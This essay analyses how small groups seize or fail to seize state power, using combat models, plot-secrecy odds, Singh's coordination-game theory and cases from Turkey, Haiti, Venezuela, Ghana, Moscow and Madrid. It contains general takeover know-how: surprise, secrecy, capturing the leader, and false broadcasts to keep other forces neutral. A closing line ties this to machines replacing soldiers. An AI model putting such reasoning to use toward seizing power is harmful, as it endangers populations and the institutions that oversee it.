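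The model that Baker and colleagues fitted to the data does not settle the matter either. They assume that a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least as large as the regime's strength. Their model therefore assumes that numbers matter, just as Capozza's assumes that they add nothing. They also assume that whether an attempt happens depends only on how much the participants would gain from success. This leaves out plotters who wait until the government is weak, who are central to Capozza's argument about timing.

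### The Wagner march, June 2023

On 23 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, declared an armed conflict with the defence ministry. By the next morning his fighters had taken Rostov-on-Don, including the headquarters of Russia's Southern Military District. A column of perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 men drove north towards Moscow. British intelligence reportedly put the total at 8,000, and Prigozhin claimed 25,000. Even the lowest figure is many times the size of any force that seized power in Togo, Seychelles, the Comoros, Grenada, Liberia or Suriname.

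Komin (2023), in the online publication Carnegie Politika, wrote that the armed forces appeared to do "next to nothing" to stop Wagner's column. According to CEPA, an American research institute, the Rostov office of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, barricaded itself inside its headquarters, and only air units received orders to stop the column. Those units did fight, and Wagner shot down at least one helicopter and a command aircraft, killing at least 13 servicemen. But about a day after the revolt began, with the column still well short of Moscow, Prigozhin accepted a deal negotiated by the president of Belarus, and his men turned back.

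Someone who sees takeovers as battles can explain most of this by the local ratio of forces rather than the size of the Russian army. The vast majority of Russian soldiers were at the front in Ukraine, according to The National Interest's *Why Prigozhin Blinked*. The commentator Sergey Migdal said in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian security officers had no desire to fight Wagner mercenaries* (2023) that thousands of elite security officers were in Moscow and paratroopers were flying in, but that nobody was available to stop the columns on the way. Wagner also depended on the defence ministry for ammunition. The column was therefore strong on the motorway but might well have lost a long fight in the capital.

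Capozza's model fits the events too. Wagner had plenty of arms, and its fighters followed their own commanders. But they were hundreds of kilometres from President Putin for most of the day, and no senior figure in Moscow publicly took Prigozhin's side. Putin denounced the revolt as treason on television, and two generals publicly appealed to the fighters to stop. Western officials later said Prigozhin had expected part of the army to join him. Most soldiers neither fought nor joined him, and he seems to have needed more from them than that. The soldiers who let the column pass had not agreed to take orders from him, and some might have fought him the next day.

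The timing fits less well with the idea that plotters wait for good odds. The defence ministry had ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which threatened Prigozhin's control of the company. According to Western officials, the FSB also discovered his plan two days in advance, and he started early as a result. Someone about to lose his position anyway has less to lose from a failed revolt, so C in the formula above is smaller and the threshold is lower. We should therefore expect such plotters to act on worse odds and to fail more often than plotters who can wait.

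It is also unclear whether Prigozhin wanted to take over the country. Partlett (2023), in *Why Prigozhin's march on Moscow was not a coup*, traces the revolt to a feud within the Russian elite. Prigozhin demanded the removal of the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, not of Putin, so the march may not meet Powell and Thyne's requirement that a coup target the chief executive. If he never tried to take power, we can learn little from his failure about whether 5,000 men could have taken it. The ease of his advance is still good evidence that an army can decline to resist a revolt without joining it.

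### What larger numbers are useful for

A force needs more people if it has to be in several places at once. The attackers in Seychelles captured three sites in quick succession, while those in the Maldives took much of the capital but failed to capture the president. Better training does not allow one person to be in two places, and under the square law, dividing a force reduces its total strength. Five separate groups of 40 have a combined strength one-fifth that of 200 people fighting together.

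Numbers also matter if loyal troops counterattack. By then both sides are alert and shooting at each other, which is closer to the situation Lanchester described than the first hour was. The attackers may not have to win outright, because undecided officers may conclude that the government will not recover if the attackers hold out long enough. But a force of a few dozen can lose most of its strength in one exchange of fire.

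Finally, a larger force looks more likely to win, and this can influence people who never meet it. Numbers might matter in this way even if Capozza is right that extra people add no weight of their own, because officers who want to be on the winning side need evidence of which side that is. Most of them cannot count the attackers and must judge by what they see and hear. This may be why the coup-makers in Seychelles claimed a far larger force than other accounts report.

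## Surprise, secrecy and the capture of the leader

Surprise reduces the force a takeover needs because, for a short time, the attackers have to beat only the guards on duty. If 300 soldiers guard a palace in three equal shifts, only about 100 are awake and armed when the attack begins, and some of those are posted at gates that aren't under attack.

Soldiers elsewhere in the city can't help until someone notices the attack, works out what it is and reaches an officer with the authority to respond. Shooting at night could be an accident or a quarrel, and even an officer who suspects a coup may not know which commanders are part of it, or whether an order to move comes from the government or the plotters. An officer who decides to respond then has to wake, arm and move the troops.

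Suppose 200 attackers reach a palace with 50 guards in their way, and loyal troops then arrive over the next six hours. Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of how quickly the attackers' position worsens:

| Time since the attack began | Defenders at the scene | Odds | Advantage each attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | 50 | 4 to 1 for the attackers | None |
| 1 hour | 200 | Even | None |
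| 3 hours | 600 | 3 to 1 against | 9 times |
| 6 hours | 2,000 | 10 to 1 against | 100 times |

These numbers are invented. The calculation ignores losses on either side and assumes that everyone who arrives will fight for the government.

The benefit of surprise fades within hours because news travels quickly. A leader who is still free can telephone loyal commanders. The attackers' own soldiers also learn what they are taking part in, which matters if their officers told them it was an exercise. Surprise delays other people's decisions but gives them no reason to side with the attackers. A battalion that would have defended the government at midnight will probably still want to at dawn, unless the government seems to have lost by then.

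### Why larger plots are harder to hide

Plotters could recruit more people to prepare for a longer fight, but each extra participant might reveal the plot. If each of n participants independently has a probability p of revealing it, the plot stays secret with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Participants | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 98% | 84% | 42% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
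| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Effectively zero |

At 1%, a group the size of the one usually credited with the Liberian coup would probably stay hidden, a group of 69 would have about even odds, and a group of 1,000 would have almost no chance. The 1% is only illustrative, and the other columns show how much the results depend on it. When p is small, the chance of staying hidden depends almost entirely on n × p, the number of people expected to give the plot away, so 100 people at 1% and 1,000 people at 0.1% both have a 37% chance.

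The assumption that each person leaks independently is unrealistic. Members of a close-knit regiment may all keep quiet, while a single informer or intercepted message can expose a whole network. Suppose each person's chance of exposing the plot, p, is 0.1% in half of all plots, which involve discreet groups, and 1.9% in the other half, which involve careless ones. The average is still 1%, but a randomly chosen plot of 1,000 people has an 18% chance of staying secret, instead of 0.004%. Nearly all of that 18% comes from the discreet groups. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the odds for large plots, although adding people to a given group does make exposure more likely.

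The number of people who know the plan in advance can also be much smaller than the number who carry it out. In the earlier example, 20 officers planned a coup and 200 people carried it out. If each person who knows the plan has a 1% chance of revealing it, the plan stays secret 82% of the time when only the 20 know and 13% of the time when all 200 do. But followers who learn the purpose at the last moment have not agreed to it and may refuse to go on.

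A leak ruins a plot only if the warning reaches someone who believes it and has time to act. Mancham heard a warning two months before he lost Seychelles and did nothing.

### Evidence from coups in progress

According to War on the Rocks, Naunihal Singh complains that scholars write about the origins and results of coups but seldom about how they unfold, and that they usually neglect failed coups. A 2023 article in the journal *Armed Forces & Society* addresses part of this gap by testing whether capturing the leader makes a coup more likely to succeed.

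The article covers 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 from Powell and Thyne's list, 193 of which succeeded. For each attempt, the researcher used news reports, biographies and histories to establish whether the plotters ever detained the leader. Capture included detaining a leader who later escaped or killing one in detention, but not surrounding one in a defended building. The researcher then fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how the probability of an outcome changes with several factors at once. Besides capture, the factors included whether a general led the coup, how democratic and how rich the country was, and how much it spent per soldier.

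With those factors held at their median values, plotters who captured the leader had about an 84% chance of success, compared with 25% for those who did not. The article also examined presidential guards, small elite units that protect the leader and answer to someone outside the army's chain of command. Plotters captured the leader in an estimated 56% of attempts where there was no such guard and 28% where there was one. These estimates exclude coups that the guard joined and those that began while the leader was abroad.

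Two cases in the article show the difference a guard can make. In November 1960, rebel officers in Saigon seized the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport, but President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard held the palace until two loyal divisions arrived from outside the city, and the rebels surrendered. President Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a militia of about 30,000 but no dedicated guard unit. On 15 August 1975, soldiers from two battalions broke into his house before dawn and killed him, while others kept the militia in its stations so that it could not reach the house in time.

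Combining the two results gives a rough estimate of how much a guard helps. If a guard lowers the chance of capture from 56% to 28%, and capture raises the chance of success from 25% to 84%, then a guard should reduce the plotters' overall chance of success from about 58% to 42%. That reduction is substantial but far smaller than the gap between 84% and 25%, because guards sometimes fail to prevent capture and coups sometimes succeed without it.

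Even this may overstate the effect. The article counts a capture at any point during the attempt, so some plotters may have caught the leader because they were already winning. Well-organised plotters are also more likely both to find the leader and to win over the army, and controlling for whether a general was in charge accounts for only part of that. If plotters choose their moment, as Capozza argues, those who expect a strong guard to stop them may never try and would be missing from the data. The article tests for this kind of selection and reports that the main results held in nearly all the alternative models. The size of the causal effect is less certain than its direction.

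Capturing the leader does not guarantee success. The Soviet plotters of 1991 held Gorbachev in Crimea and still failed. Captors can sometimes use a leader's authority, but only as long as people accept orders from a prisoner. Malian soldiers made their president resign on television in 2020, and the Spanish used the Inca emperor Atahualpa's authority for some months.

The evidence on communications is much more limited. Luttwak and Singh both consider broadcasting important, largely because of its effect on units that have not yet taken a side. But the *Armed Forces & Society* article did not measure whether plotters held radio or television stations, and it leaves the stations' importance to future research. The rebels in Saigon lost even though they held the stations.

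### Turkey, July 2016: the president stayed free

Turkey's general staff later counted 8,651 participants in the coup attempt of 15 July 2016, about 1.5% of the armed forces. The plotters had intended to start at 3 a.m. on 16 July. On the afternoon of 15 July, an army pilot warned the national intelligence agency, and the plotters brought the operation forward to that evening, when people were awake and the streets were busy. The government made poor use of the warning, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said he first heard of the coup from his brother-in-law, but the plotters still lost much of their surprise.

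Erdoğan was on holiday on the coast and had left his hotel by the time commandos attacked it. The plotters captured the chief of the general staff and forced a state television presenter to read their declaration. But the prime minister had already denounced the coup by telephone on another channel. Shortly after midnight, Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk by video call, on a phone the presenter held up to the camera, and asked people to go to the squares and airports. Large crowds did so. The army commander in Istanbul publicly rejected the coup, police fought the plotters, and by morning soldiers were surrendering on the Bosphorus Bridge. About 250 people died opposing the attempt.

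The video call proved that the president was alive and had not given up, but the coup also had little support within the army. Most of the senior command had never joined the plotters, and some of the soldiers on the streets said their officers had told them they were on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack. The coup would have had a better chance if the commandos had arrived earlier, but the plotters controlled only a small part of the army and would still have needed the rest to obey them.

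### Haiti, July 2021: the president died and the state did not change hands

Around 1 a.m. on 7 July 2021, gunmen entered Haitian President Jovenel Moïse's private home above Port-au-Prince and shot him dead. Haitian police put the group at 28 people, 26 of them Colombians and two Haitian Americans. The gunmen had shouted that they were carrying out an American drug enforcement operation. None of the president's guards died, and investigators later accused members of his security detail of helping the attackers.

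As an assault on a leader, this was about as successful as any of the coups described so far, but it gained the attackers nothing politically. No police unit declared for them, and no ministry took their orders. Within two days, the police had killed at least three of the Colombians and detained 17 suspects. The acting prime minister, Claude Joseph, took charge and declared a state of siege. Two weeks later he gave way to Ariel Henry, whom Moïse had named prime minister shortly before his death and whom foreign ambassadors supported.

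American prosecutors said that the conspirators planned to replace the president with a little-known doctor and pastor, and later chose a former judge instead. Neither had a following in the police or the government that could have turned the killing into a takeover. The men who carried out the assassination ended up dead, in prison or on the run. Who ordered it remains in dispute, so someone behind it may have gained in a way that is not publicly known.

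### Venezuela, January 2026: a captured president and a surviving government

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to stand trial. The raid was a foreign operation, not a coup, but it is an unusually clear test of decapitation, the killing or capture of a state's leader.

The American military said its helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 2:01 a.m. local time and were back over the sea with him by 4:29, according to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026), a transcript of that day's press conference. Dan Caine, the senior American general, said his forces had "maintained totally the element of surprise", while President Trump said of the defenders that "they knew we were coming". Both could be right, because Venezuela could see an American fleet offshore and had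 reason to expect an attack, but did not know the night or the hour. Caine said the force had been ready since early December and was waiting partly for the weather, so the defenders would have had to stay fully alert for weeks.

The American government also did not tell members of Congress beforehand, Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed. Trump added that Congress "has a tendency to leak". Two newspapers reportedly found out anyway, but the news did not reach Caracas in time to affect the operation.

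*Budgetary Costs of U.S. Military Operations in Venezuela, the Caribbean* (Homestead and Kavanagh, 2026) puts the force that raided Maduro's compound at about 200 special operations personnel, far below 1% of Venezuela's armed forces. Surprise and a small ground force were enough only in combination with overwhelming strength in the air, so the raid does not show that 200 people alone can remove the head of a large state. At least 150 aircraft, flying from 20 bases by Caine's account, supported the raid and attacked Venezuela's air defences on the way in. An aircraft carrier, an amphibious group and thousands of sailors and marines backed them up, and intelligence agencies had spent months learning where Maduro slept and how he moved. The defenders fought back and hit one helicopter. About 75 people died, including 32 Cuban personnel and at least 23 Venezuelan security officers.

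Trump announced that the United States would "run the country" until a transition, but Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and the government Maduro had led stayed in place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026), Rodríguez dismissed some Maduro loyalists and replaced the defence minister with a former head of military intelligence. Interior Minister Diosdado Cabello, who is under indictment in the United States, kept his post, and the opposition politician who had apparently won the 2024 election remained in exile. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reports that in late October Rodríguez promised elections without setting a date and presented herself as the person to oversee them because "I know this state". Mann's *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026) reports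 that she was still acting president in mid-November.

The United States nevertheless gained much influence. According to the Congressional Research Service, American pressure gave it control over Venezuela's oil sales and their proceeds, and led to an amnesty law, the release of some political prisoners and weaker ties with Cuba and Iran. This is the best evidence here that removing a leader can change how a state behaves, but the raid was only one source of that influence. Trump had a larger second attack ready and told other Venezuelan leaders that what happened to Maduro could happen to them. His government could also withhold oil money and lift sanctions, as it did for Rodríguez in April.

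Some of the cooperation may have begun before the raid. Rodríguez publicly denounced Maduro's capture as a kidnapping, but anonymous officials told reporters that she had let Washington know in December that he had to go. If so, the Americans had reason to think before the raid that someone senior in Maduro's government would work with them.

### What a captured leader is worth

The attackers in Turkey had by far the most people of the three groups and were the only ones who failed to reach the leader. A few dozen gunmen killed Haiti's president. When the task is only to reach the leader, good information and a weak or slow guard can matter much more than numbers, so small forces will sometimes succeed, even against large states.

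Surprise can give attackers an opening and sometimes let them capture the leader, but it can't make people obey them afterward. Soldiers and officials mostly obey an office, and someone else can fill it. In Haiti and Venezuela, that person came from the existing government within days. Denard had brought his own candidate to replace the leader of the Comoros, whereas the Americans bargained with, and threatened, Venezuela's sitting vice president.

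## Why the rest of the army stands aside

Most soldiers learn about a coup only after it has started, and they may have to choose a side within hours, without knowing what the officers in the next barracks will do. Naunihal Singh argues that they mostly choose the side they expect other soldiers to choose, even if they would prefer the other side to win. If Singh is right, an unpopular minority can take power as long as enough officers expect it to succeed.

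### A coordination game

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) combines data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 with 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. The interviews covered ten attempts in Ghana, according to a post by Singh quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016). The book examines seven Ghanaian attempts and the 1991 Soviet coup in detail. Singh's definition of a coup and one-week test of success resemble Powell and Thyne's. Of the 471 attempts, 238 succeeded (51%).

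Singh calls a coup attempt a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as the political science site Good Authority quotes the book. He rejects the common views of coups as battles, a view associated with Luttwak, and as elections within the army, in which officers back whichever side they think is right.

Officers have reason to do what other officers are doing, because the losers of a coup may go to prison or be shot, and because a coup that splits the army evenly can become a civil war. In the interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), Singh gives the example of the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup in 1936 that neither succeeded nor collapsed. He adds that officers sometimes say they preferred one side but backed the other because it was starting to win and they put stability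 first. Officers also told Singh that they would not sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. That reluctance would help explain why most coups kill few people.

Turkey provides examples of both motives. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* (Hale, 2018) describes how the general commanding the Third Army, far from the capital, avoided taking sides until the last moment during the successful coup of 1960. In February 1962, Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in Ankara and at one point seemed about to take the presidential complex. But the chief of the general staff and most of the army opposed him, and he backed down rather than provoke a civil war.

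### When a unit joins, waits or resists

A small model shows how these motives can keep most of an army in its barracks. Suppose a coup has begun and a unit's commander believes it will succeed with probability q. The commander can join, resist or stand aside. The payoffs below are invented, and the loss from being on the losing side is three times the gain from being on the winning side.

| Choice | If the coup succeeds | If the coup fails | Expected payoff |
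|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 1 | −3 | q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3 |
| Stand aside | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resist | −3 | 1 | (1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q |

Joining is better than standing aside only if 4q − 3 is above zero, so q must exceed 0.75. Resisting is better than standing aside only if q is below 0.25. A commander whose estimate is between 0.25 and 0.75 will wait.

The waiting range is wide because losing is much worse than winning is good. If the gain and the loss were equal, both thresholds would be 0.5, and almost nobody would wait. Fear of civil war widens the range further. If taking part in a fight between soldiers reduces a commander's payoff by an extra 0.5 whichever side wins, commanders join only above 0.875 and resist only below 0.125.

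Suppose a capital has one battalion of plotters, a small palace guard and ten other battalions whose commanders would all rather keep the president. If all ten commanders put q at 0.5, they all wait, and the plotters can win by defeating only the guard, with the support of just one battalion in eleven. If they all put q at 0.2, they all resist, and the plotters are outnumbered by more than ten to one. The soldiers, weapons and political views are the same in both cases.

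Waiting also changes what the commanders expect. If the plotters still hold the palace at noon and nobody has attacked them, the commanders have reason to raise their estimates of q. Once the first commander's estimate passes 0.75 and he declares for the plotters, the others have another reason to raise theirs. The process can run the other way if one battalion resists early and survives. The army can therefore unite behind either side, and the model does not predict which, because q depends partly on what the commanders think it is.

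The most important assumption is that standing aside is safe whoever wins. In Capozza's model, undecided officers instead hurry to join because they fear a purge. Waiting is attractive only where the winners usually leave neutral officers alone.

### Why broadcasts and buildings matter

Suppose the plotters telephone each of the ten commanders and say that the president has fled. A commander might believe this and still do nothing, because the other nine may not have received the call or believed it. If the plotters announce the same thing on national radio, each commander hears it and knows that the others are hearing it. This is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Singh borrowed much of this part of the theory from the political scientist Michael Chwe, who had studied how public ceremonies create common knowledge.

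An announcement can be false. Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, *Seizing Power*, says that plotters in Singh's account try to bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides, which Singh calls "making a fact". Holding a captured building, such as the government's radio station, is harder to fake than a claim of support, because a government in full control would not let rebels keep it.

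We can estimate how much such evidence should change a commander's mind. Suppose plotters capture the station in 80% of coups that succeed and 30% of coups that fail. A commander who starts with q at 0.2 then hears the plotters on the air. Out of 100 such coups, 20 would succeed, and the plotters would hold the station in 16 of them. The other 80 would fail, and the plotters would hold the station in 24 of them. The commander's new estimate is therefore 16 out of 40, or 0.4. The commander still expects the coup to fail and would still prefer that it did, but no longer thinks it worth fighting, because the estimate is now above 0.25.

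Public announcements can also help the government. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944. In the early afternoon, when nobody was sure whether Hitler was alive, the plotters influenced many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the coup. But the plotters never took the radio stations, and after propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels announced on the air that Hitler had survived, even some of their supporters began to desert them.

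### Success rates by rank

Singh's main statistical evidence is that coups led by senior officers succeed more often. Albrecht and colleagues give Singh's definitions of the three levels, and Hale gives the success rates:

| Level | Leaders | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Usually generals | Almost 70% |
| Middle | Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels | Just over 40% |
| Bottom | Captains and below, including sergeants and enlisted soldiers | Under 30% |

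Singh's explanation is that generals can use their connections and influence to shape what the rest of the army believes. A colonel in a distant garrison has good reason to believe several generals who say that the government has fallen, but if a sergeant says it, the colonel may suspect a mutiny in a single barracks.

The middle group helps compare this explanation with the view of coups as battles. Majors and colonels directly command the fighting units, so if combat decided coups, they should do at least as well as generals, who mostly sit in headquarters. But Sutton points out that generals may also have more military power, since they can give orders to colonels. Hale explains the success of coups led by the whole high command more simply. Officers in the middle carry out orders from the top as usual, and if they obey out of habit, they need not be guessing what anyone else will do.

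Albrecht and colleagues found an even larger gap when they sorted coup-makers by political position instead of rank. Political insiders, including defence ministers, service chiefs and members of ruling juntas, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts (about 146 of 191), while outsiders succeeded in 29% (about 83 of 286). The two classifications can give different results. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser counts as an outsider in the Egyptian coup of 1952, even though a general took part, and as an insider in the 1954 coup, when he already sat on the junta. The larger gap fits Singh's emphasis on influence, but insiders may also know better when the government is weak and wait until then to act.

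Sergeants led the small coups in Togo, Liberia and Suriname, so all three belong to a group of coups that fails more than 70% of the time.

### Ghana, 1967 and 1979

On 17 April 1967, three lieutenants led about 120 soldiers into Accra, Ghana, to overthrow the military government that had taken power the year before. They captured the radio station and announced that they had taken over. They also killed one of the government's leading generals. According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh argues that they came close to succeeding because they controlled what people heard. This produced a "fog of coup", in which senior officers did not know what was happening and held back from opposing the plotters. The attempt ended when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters.

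The senior officers behaved as the model predicts for people with q between 0.25 and 0.75. The officers who made the arrests are harder to explain. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, thinks the case shows loyalty overriding both coordination and messaging, and finds it odd that Singh uses it to support the theory. A defender of the theory could reply that these officers had learned how few the plotters were and lowered their estimate of q. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what the officers believed before they acted.

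A later coup in Ghana shows that holding the station is not always enough. Early on 4 June 1979, soldiers freed Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, who was facing a court martial for a failed coup three weeks earlier, and took him to the radio station, where he announced that "the ranks have just taken over the destiny of this country", as allAfrica quotes him, and warned officers not to stand in their way. According to the newsletter Africa Confidential, the army commander, Neville Odartey-Wellington, then fought his way into the station with an armoured car and announced that the coup had been defeated. He later appealed to Rawlings to come for talks instead. After more fighting, Rawlings's side killed him, and Rawlings took power.

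Singh's theory can explain why the second broadcast failed, since listeners had little reason to believe that the government had won once its commander was asking the rebels to negotiate. But in his broadcast, Rawlings also spoke of the ranks' hatred of officers after years of suppression. Many junior soldiers may have joined because they shared that hatred, whatever they thought of the rebels' chances.

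### Moscow, August 1991

The leaders of the Soviet coup commanded about as much force as any plotters could hope for. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. On 19 August they sent several thousand troops and hundreds of armoured vehicles into Moscow. Plots led from the top succeed almost 70% of the time in Singh's data, but this one collapsed within three days.

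The plotters held Gorbachev but not Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament building and denounced the coup from atop a tank. That evening state television, which the plotters supposedly controlled, showed him doing it. The same day, the plotters' acting president gave a press conference at which his hands visibly shook. Tens of thousands of people gathered around the parliament, and a few army units joined Yeltsin's side.

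As Orbach summarises Singh's account, Yeltsin's supporters used misinformation to persuade the army and the public that the plotters had no support and that soldiers were leaving them in large numbers. The plotters themselves came to believe it. They were almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city on 21 August.

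The outcome is strong evidence against the view of coups as battles, because the stronger side gave up without fighting. It is less clear that expectations alone explain it. Soviet soldiers had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and many officers felt that the politicians had left the army to take the blame. An officer who remembered this might have refused to attack a crowd even if he was sure the coup would succeed. The crowd may therefore have both made the plotters look weak and made officers reluctant to order an attack on the parliament.

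### Madrid, February 1981

In Spain, a public broadcast helped keep the army united behind the government. On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 members of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, stormed the lower house of parliament during a vote on a new prime minister and took the deputies and cabinet hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets. The plotters hoped that other regional commanders would follow him, and claimed that King Juan Carlos, the commander-in-chief, was on their side.

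This claim was a strong signal while officers believed it. An armoured division near Madrid began to prepare for action, and some troops occupied the state broadcaster. But the division's commander telephoned the palace to ask whether a general who was supposed to be with the king had arrived. He learned that the general was neither there nor expected, and called off the operation. The king and his staff spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders, some of whom avoided committing themselves. At 1:14 a.m., almost seven hours after the attack on parliament, Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and announced that he had ordered the military authorities to defend the constitutional order. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks before dawn. The coup attempt ended without any deaths when Tejero surrendered around midday.

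The broadcast was only part of the reason the coup failed, because the king's telephone calls had already stopped much of its potential support. Each general who had spoken to the king knew his position but could not be sure what the others had heard or whether they believed it. After the broadcast, every officer knew that the others had also seen the king oppose the coup, so anyone who still joined it would have expected to be nearly alone.

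Some officers, however, seem to have been following orders rather than estimating the coup's chances. Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the general in charge of the Madrid region, kept his troops loyal that night. According to Alberto Oliart, who became defence minister a few days later, Quintana Lacaci told him he would have stormed parliament if the king had ordered it.

Orbach describes a similar case in Japan. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and assassinated several political and military leaders. In the first hours, senior officers who sympathised with the rebels were better placed than those who opposed them, and undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Within days, the rebel officers' senior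 allies had abandoned them and their soldiers had deserted. Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows, because the emperor's order had such influence only in a country that considered him divine.

In both countries, the ruler's intervention changed what officers expected of each other, as Singh's theory requires. It had this effect only because most officers already believed that the others would obey the ruler.

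### Loyalty, grievance and ethnicity

Soldiers do not all face the same payoffs. Suppose the Krahn soldiers who stayed loyal to Doe in Liberia in 1985 expected a new government to punish them whether they had resisted the coup, stood aside or joined it. In the model, their payoff if the coup succeeded would then be −3 whether they resisted or stood aside. If it failed, they would get 1 for resisting and 0 for standing aside. Resisting is never worse and sometimes better, so these soldiers should fight however poor they think the government's chances are.

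Grievances also change the calculation. If an officer hates the government enough that overthrowing it is worth 3 instead of 1, joining becomes worthwhile once q passes 0.5. The game can therefore accommodate ethnicity, loyalty and resentment, but then who holds which grudge explains much of the outcome, rather than coordination. Sutton makes the related point that the theory assumes both factions will put avoiding bloodshed ahead of their own interests and beliefs.

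Singh answers this kind of objection with the interviews, in which most of the Ghanaian officers said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they supported. Orbach mainly doubts this evidence because seven of the book's eight detailed cases come from one country, Ghana. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one like Chile in 1973, where a coup was a complete break with legitimacy. Officers who have lived through several coups may well have learned to wait and see who is winning, while those who have never seen one have less experience to base their expectations on and may rely more on their oath or their orders.

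### Measuring expectations before the outcome is known

The theory would be most useful if we could measure q before a coup was over, but nobody records what officers expect during a coup. Researchers usually infer it afterward, which can make the explanation circular. In Turkey in 2016, for example, most of the army ignored the plotters' declaration on state television. In an interview reproduced in *Why Turkey's coup failed, according to an expert* (2016), on the blog Meksford, Singh explained that most of the military in a coup is "sitting in the middle" and picks the likely winner. The article concludes that the plotters failed to make success look likely. But if we call a broadcast effective only when the coup succeeds, no failed coup can count against the theory.

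Singh partly avoids this problem by using two things that researchers can observe beforehand, the rank of the plotters and the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country. He reasons that soldiers who have seen a coup succeed will expect the next one to succeed too. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer is not convinced, because soldiers could easily blame an earlier failure on its leaders' incompetence and ignore it when a respected officer tries again. Countries with many successful coups may also have weak governments that would be easy to overthrow whatever soldiers expected.

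Interviews can fill some of the gap, but people's accounts of their own motives can be unreliable. Singh told Democracy Paradox that he spent around six hours with each participant, spoke to others who knew them, and still could not establish why they had acted. Some convincingly described their coup as a response to a leader's recent abuses, but he then found they had begun plotting years earlier. Their memories of what they expected could be just as unreliable. Someone who backed the winner may remember having been confident all along, and someone who backed a coup that later became unpopular may find it easier to say he was only following the majority.

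### Do civilians matter?

In the post that Marginal Revolution quotes, Singh writes that the dynamics of a coup are "almost entirely internal to the military". He found that plotters gave little thought to how the public would react, mostly because they assumed people would support them. Once a coup had begun, soldiers rarely considered public opinion when choosing a side, according to an extract on Good Authority. Coups were also no less likely to succeed against democracies or governments with fast-growing economies, which he assumed to be fairly popular. These are rough measures of popularity, since a dictator can be more popular than an elected president.

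Esen and Gumuscu (2017) explain Turkey's failed coup differently. They argue that it failed because it lacked political support, popular support, and access to mainstream and social media. All the main opposition parties condemned it, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. Orbach adds that with so many television channels and phones, plotters can no longer make success look certain with a single broadcast. If so, civilians matter more now than in most of the cases Singh studied, because they can show soldiers in real time that a coup is meeting resistance. Officers would still be playing a coordination game, but they would have to predict how civilians will behave as well as the rest of the army.

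Singh's position leaves more room for legitimacy to affect whether coups begin than how they end. In the 2022 interview he said that established democracies and well-organised dictatorships rarely face successful coups, and that countries in between are the most vulnerable. Both kinds of government may have more legitimacy, or their institutions may be better at discovering plots early. Singh said researchers do not know which explanation is right.

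## Legitimacy, and holding a country that does not consent

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) how a few people manage to govern so many. He argued that the governed always have more force than their rulers, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of tyrannies. A Roman emperor could drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he needed guards to do it, and he had to lead the guards by their opinions.

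Hume distinguished several kinds of opinion that lead people to obey a government. They may think it is useful and that nothing better could easily replace it. They may also believe it has a right to power, which Hume thought came mostly from long habit. Legitimacy here means this second belief. Hume thought fear couldn't be the foundation of a government's power, because a tyrant's own strength reaches "but a small way" and the rest of his power depends on what we think, or on "the presumed opinion of others".

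That last phrase comes close to Singh's theory of coups. A guard who despises the tyrant may still obey because he expects the other guards to obey. Obedience is therefore poor evidence of legitimacy, since a ruler can survive even if nobody thinks he is entitled to rule, as long as everyone expects everyone else to obey.

Hume's premise is too simple, because the governed outnumber their rulers but often have fewer weapons and much less organisation. His point about the guards still holds. Legitimacy affects whether soldiers carry out their orders on the first day of a takeover, and later whether officials and workers do what the new rulers need. Machines that could replace strikers and reluctant soldiers would weaken the argument, but nobody in the following cases had them.

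### Berlin, March 1920: soldiers without a government

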